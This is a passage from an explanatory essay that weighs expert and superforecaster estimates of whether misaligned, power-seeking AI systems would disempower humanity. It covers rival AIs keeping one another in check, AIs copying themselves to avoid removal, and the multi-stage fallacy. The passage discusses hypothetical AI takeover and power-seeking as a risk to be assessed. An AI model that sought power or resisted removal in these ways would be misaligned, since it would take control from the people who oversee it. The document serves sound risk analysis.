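| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 9% | Warnings should prevent large failures in the first place |
| Eli Lifland | 80% | 72% | Too many actors could deploy a dangerous system |
| David Wallace | 75% | 71% | His objections concern earlier premises, such as how soon the systems arrive |
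| Neel Nanda | 64% | 40% | The report should treat warning shots separately and say more about human biases |
| Benjamin Levinstein | 50% | 40% | Much depends on the balance between aligned and misaligned AIs |
| Christian Tarsney | 50% | 20% | People have a somewhat better chance of avoiding large failures |
| Joe Carlsmith | 40% | 26% | People might recover, but the situation would be dire |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | It may be easy to select for AIs that do not seek power |
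| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 20% | 13% | Rival AIs and control of computing power would keep a misaligned AI in check |
| David Thorstad | 0.5% | 0.15% | He doubts that disempowerment would be permanent |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Far below 1% | Far below 1% | Human misuse of AI might provide the warnings that lead people to fix problems |

Nate Soares is missing from the table because he used a shorter version of the argument, which merges the last three premises into one. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he put the merged premise at 95%, compared with about 25% when Carlsmith's last three figures are multiplied. Soares also gave off-the-cuff estimates for all six premises, including 95% for the fifth.

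The estimate for the fifth premise can mislead on its own, as the anonymous software engineer's review shows. This reviewer gave the fifth premise 90% but the fourth only 10%, reasoning that warnings and corrections should stop failures from causing a trillion dollars of damage. The 90% applies only if that much damage has already occurred, which would mean those corrections had failed. Multiplying the two estimates gives 9%, a lower combined probability than Garfinkel's or Aschenbrenner's.

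The median estimate among these eleven reviewers is 50%, but they are not a random sample of experts. Carlsmith also acknowledges that the people he talks to most about AI risk tend to be worried about it already.

### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Carlsmith worked, hired Good Judgment under a $231,000 contract to have superforecasters review the report. Carlsmith (2023) describes the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The forecasters first answered alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform and made their last updates in May 2023.

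Their median for the fifth premise was 5%. They gave higher figures than Carlsmith for the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%) and much lower ones for the fourth and sixth (25% and 40%). So they thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would be able to build such systems and would struggle to make them safe, but they expected far less harm to follow.

The forecasters' median estimate for the whole argument was 1%, but multiplying their medians for the six premises gives only 0.2%. The two figures can differ because a different forecaster may be in the middle for each premise. The forecasters may also have underestimated how closely the premises are connected.

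Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards their view, because he did not find most of their written arguments persuasive and their record on questions decades ahead is less proven. However, he accepts that higher estimates from them would have made him more confident, so lower ones should make him less confident. He defers to them least on the sixth premise, which he considers substantially a question of ethics.

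*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares forecasters who are concerned about AI with sceptical ones. Questions about alignment were the most likely to change the concerned group's minds, while the sceptics were most likely to be moved by questions about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. More discussion might not bring the groups together, because they want different evidence. They also disagreed less about risk over longer periods, so some of their disagreement was about timing.

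### Different machines and different speeds

Soares's 95% and Carlsmith's 40% are partly about different systems. Carlsmith's premises also cover AIs far below superintelligence, where the capability gap is much smaller. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares says he is using his own idea of a dangerous system, one that can think deeply enough to reach what he calls "the Scary Stuff", such as nanotechnology, so his estimate is mostly about a large capability gap. He admits that this difference may explain some of their disagreement.

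Aschenbrenner's optimism depends on gradual progress. He agrees that people would be doomed if somebody in a garage could suddenly build a superintelligent AI in a world otherwise like today's.

### Whether rivals would keep AIs in check

Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, argues that competition generally keeps powerful agents with bad aims in check. His example is China, which he says has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. In his view, a misaligned AI would likewise face many other AIs, and people could deny it computing power by intercepting chip shipments or bombing its data centres.

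Carlsmith replies that AIs could keep one another in check and still leave people with no power. He imagines a world of powerful AIs, each trying to maximize clicks on a different website. None can defeat the rest, but people can no longer compete with any of them.

To remain competitive, people would need trustworthy AIs as capable as the misaligned ones, or some other advantage, such as control of chips. Carlsmith thinks the other advantages would be temporary at best. He adds that, once trained, an AI might be dangerous with only a small share of the world's computers.

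Carlsmith's reply works for his own premise, which is about AIs in aggregate. Aschenbrenner's point is a stronger objection to the claim that a single takeover attempt would succeed. If the website AIs hold one another back, an attempt by any one of them would probably fail. Competition among AIs could therefore lower the chance that a given attempt succeeds and still leave humanity likely to lose control.

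Aschenbrenner also doubts that many different AIs would all go wrong together. American and Chinese military AIs, for example, would have to stop opposing each other and cooperate against people. Carlsmith answers that if nobody has worked out how to align such systems, every developer will build misaligned ones. This explains why the AIs might all be misaligned, but they would still have to cooperate to take over as a coalition.

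### What counts as permanent disempowerment

In his answers to the same *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel says he finds it hard to give the central claim a probability because he isn't sure which outcomes count. He says human extinction obviously counts, as does a government of AIs that imprisons people. But he asks whether it would also count if software copies of human brains came to dominate the economy, as they do in Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*.

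Carlsmith says the answer depends on whether the copies count as human and how intentional the change was. He regards it as an edge case if people gave up power through a series of voluntary trades but would not have wanted the result on reflection. He does count people as disempowered if nobody persecutes them but they lack the resources to pursue their aims, especially in space. A reviewer who considered only extinction or imprisonment would give a lower figure than one who also included this outcome.

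Carlsmith also considers a compromise in which people share power with misaligned AIs they can't remove, perhaps because the AIs have made too many copies of themselves. People would not be completely disempowered, but he doubts the compromise would be stable, because the AIs would still have reasons to seek more power. The more likely someone thinks such compromises are to last, the lower the probability they should give the fifth premise.

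### Views since 2025

In their 2025 book, Soares and Yudkowsky describe humanity's defeat by a superintelligence as an easy call, which is a stronger claim than the 95% Soares gave in 2021. But the claim is only about superintelligence, so we can't infer from it what Soares would now say about all the systems in Carlsmith's premises.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, still finds the argument unconvincing. He says critics could challenge the fifth premise by distinguishing kinds of disempowerment and asking whether the worst would happen. He himself argues against the idea that AIs with almost any goals would seek power on a catastrophic scale. He explains that he has uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. If most AIs were similar, few would attempt a takeover, but an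 AI that did try would be just as likely to succeed.

*Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a recent introduction by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, merges Carlsmith's last two premises in its list of core claims and says only that AIs "could successfully disempower humanity". Someone could accept that claim whether they put the chance at 5% or 95%.

### Whether six steps make the total too low

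Soares thinks Carlsmith's method biases his estimate downwards. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain may give each step of an argument a probability near 50%, so the total for n steps falls towards 1/2ⁿ, whatever the argument is about. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares notes that Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures and worries that it mostly reflects this bias, which he calls the multi-stage fallacy.

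Multiplying six conditional probabilities is valid if each one is correct, but people may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true when they estimate the later ones. Suppose there is a 50% chance that institutions are competent. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Competent institutions | Incompetent institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a trillion-dollar failure | 30% | 90% |
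| Chance of disempowerment after such a failure | 10% | 80% |

The overall chance of a large failure is 60%, and three-quarters of those failures happen in the incompetent world. The chance of disempowerment after a failure is 10% in the competent world and 80% in the incompetent one, so the weighted average is 62.5% and the total chance of disempowerment is 37.5%. A forecaster who forgot that a large failure is evidence of incompetence might weight the two worlds equally, which would give 45% after a failure and a total of 27%.

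Some of the reviewers may have made this kind of mistake. In *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Garfinkel says he was surprised that his figures multiplied to only 0.4%, because he would have guessed closer to a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate is 65%. However, the direct guesses might be the mistaken ones, since people can also forget how many things have to happen for a prediction to come true.

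A reader of the reviews pointed out that giving a premise a probability of 100% has the same effect as leaving it out. Someone could add ten trivial premises, such as the absence of a cosmic disaster, and give each 99%, which would lower the total by about a tenth for no good reason. Giving some premises very high probabilities may therefore be less arrogant than it looks.

Carlsmith replies that some arguments do have many steps. If someone predicts that a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, it is right to multiply the probabilities. He thinks his argument makes at least three separate claims, which reasonable people can doubt for different reasons. They are that AI will arrive, that alignment will be a real problem, and that people will fail to deal with it.

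Soares shows how the same method could make survival look unlikely. Suppose humanity can survive only if it has twenty years to prepare, an easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of having all three is only 22.5%. Carlsmith answers that people might survive even if one or more were missing. If they had a 30% chance of surviving in that case, and were sure to survive with all three, their total chance would be about 46%.

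Lifland makes a related complaint, that Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to ask whether some particular AI would disempower humanity. He thinks they should ask how people could reach a position where nobody would deploy an AI capable of doing so, much as players of a board game look for positions that would make them fairly sure of winning. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), even though each developer looked fairly safe.

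Carlsmith agrees that such a position matters and that he could have emphasised it more. But he thinks an estimate of humanity's chance of a good future would be too broad, because it would include human misuse of AI and disasters unrelated to AI. Lifland answers that people still need to know what would make the world stable enough to avoid catastrophe.

These criticisms have some force against Carlsmith's 40%. He told Soares he was thinking of revising it because a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment might be more closely connected than he had assumed. The multi-stage fallacy is a reason to check each figure, but it can't show that 95% is right.

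### The effect on the total risk

If Carlsmith's other five figures stay the same and the fifth is p, the total is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × p × 0.95 ≈ 0.128p

| Fifth premise | Total risk | Compared with Carlsmith's total |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (certainty) | 12.8% | 2.5 times |
| 95% (Kokotajlo) | 12.2% | 2.4 times |
| 40% (Carlsmith) | 5.1% | The same |
| 5% (superforecasters) | 0.64% | One-eighth |
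| 0.5% (Thorstad) | 0.064% | One-eightieth |

Raising Carlsmith's fifth figure, the 40% chance that the AIs would succeed, to its maximum of 100% would multiply his total by 2.5. Lowering it can shrink the total by any factor, since dividing the figure by ten also divides the total by ten. The two directions are more even in percentage points, since raising the figure to 100% would add 7.7 points and lowering it to zero would remove 5.1.

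If Carlsmith's fifth premise, that AIs would disempower humanity after a trillion-dollar failure, were certain and his other estimates stayed the same, his total would rise only to 13%. Soares's six quick figures multiply to 69%, more than thirteen times Carlsmith's actual total. The fifth premise is the largest single difference, accounting for a factor of about 2.4, but Soares's 90% for the difficulty of alignment accounts for nearly as much, a factor of 2.25.

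The fifth premise accounts for more of the superforecasters' low total than of Thorstad's. They give it 5%, an eighth of Carlsmith's figure and a larger difference than on any other premise. Thorstad gives it 0.5%, an eightieth of Carlsmith's figure, but he gives the third premise only 0.1%, a four-hundredth of Carlsmith's. He would therefore think the total risk tiny even if he were certain that a large failure would lead to disempowerment.

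This calculation changes only the fifth premise's probability, but evidence that takeover is easy should also raise the fourth's. If the fourth rose from 65% to 85% and the fifth rose to 95%, the total would be about 16% instead of 12%.
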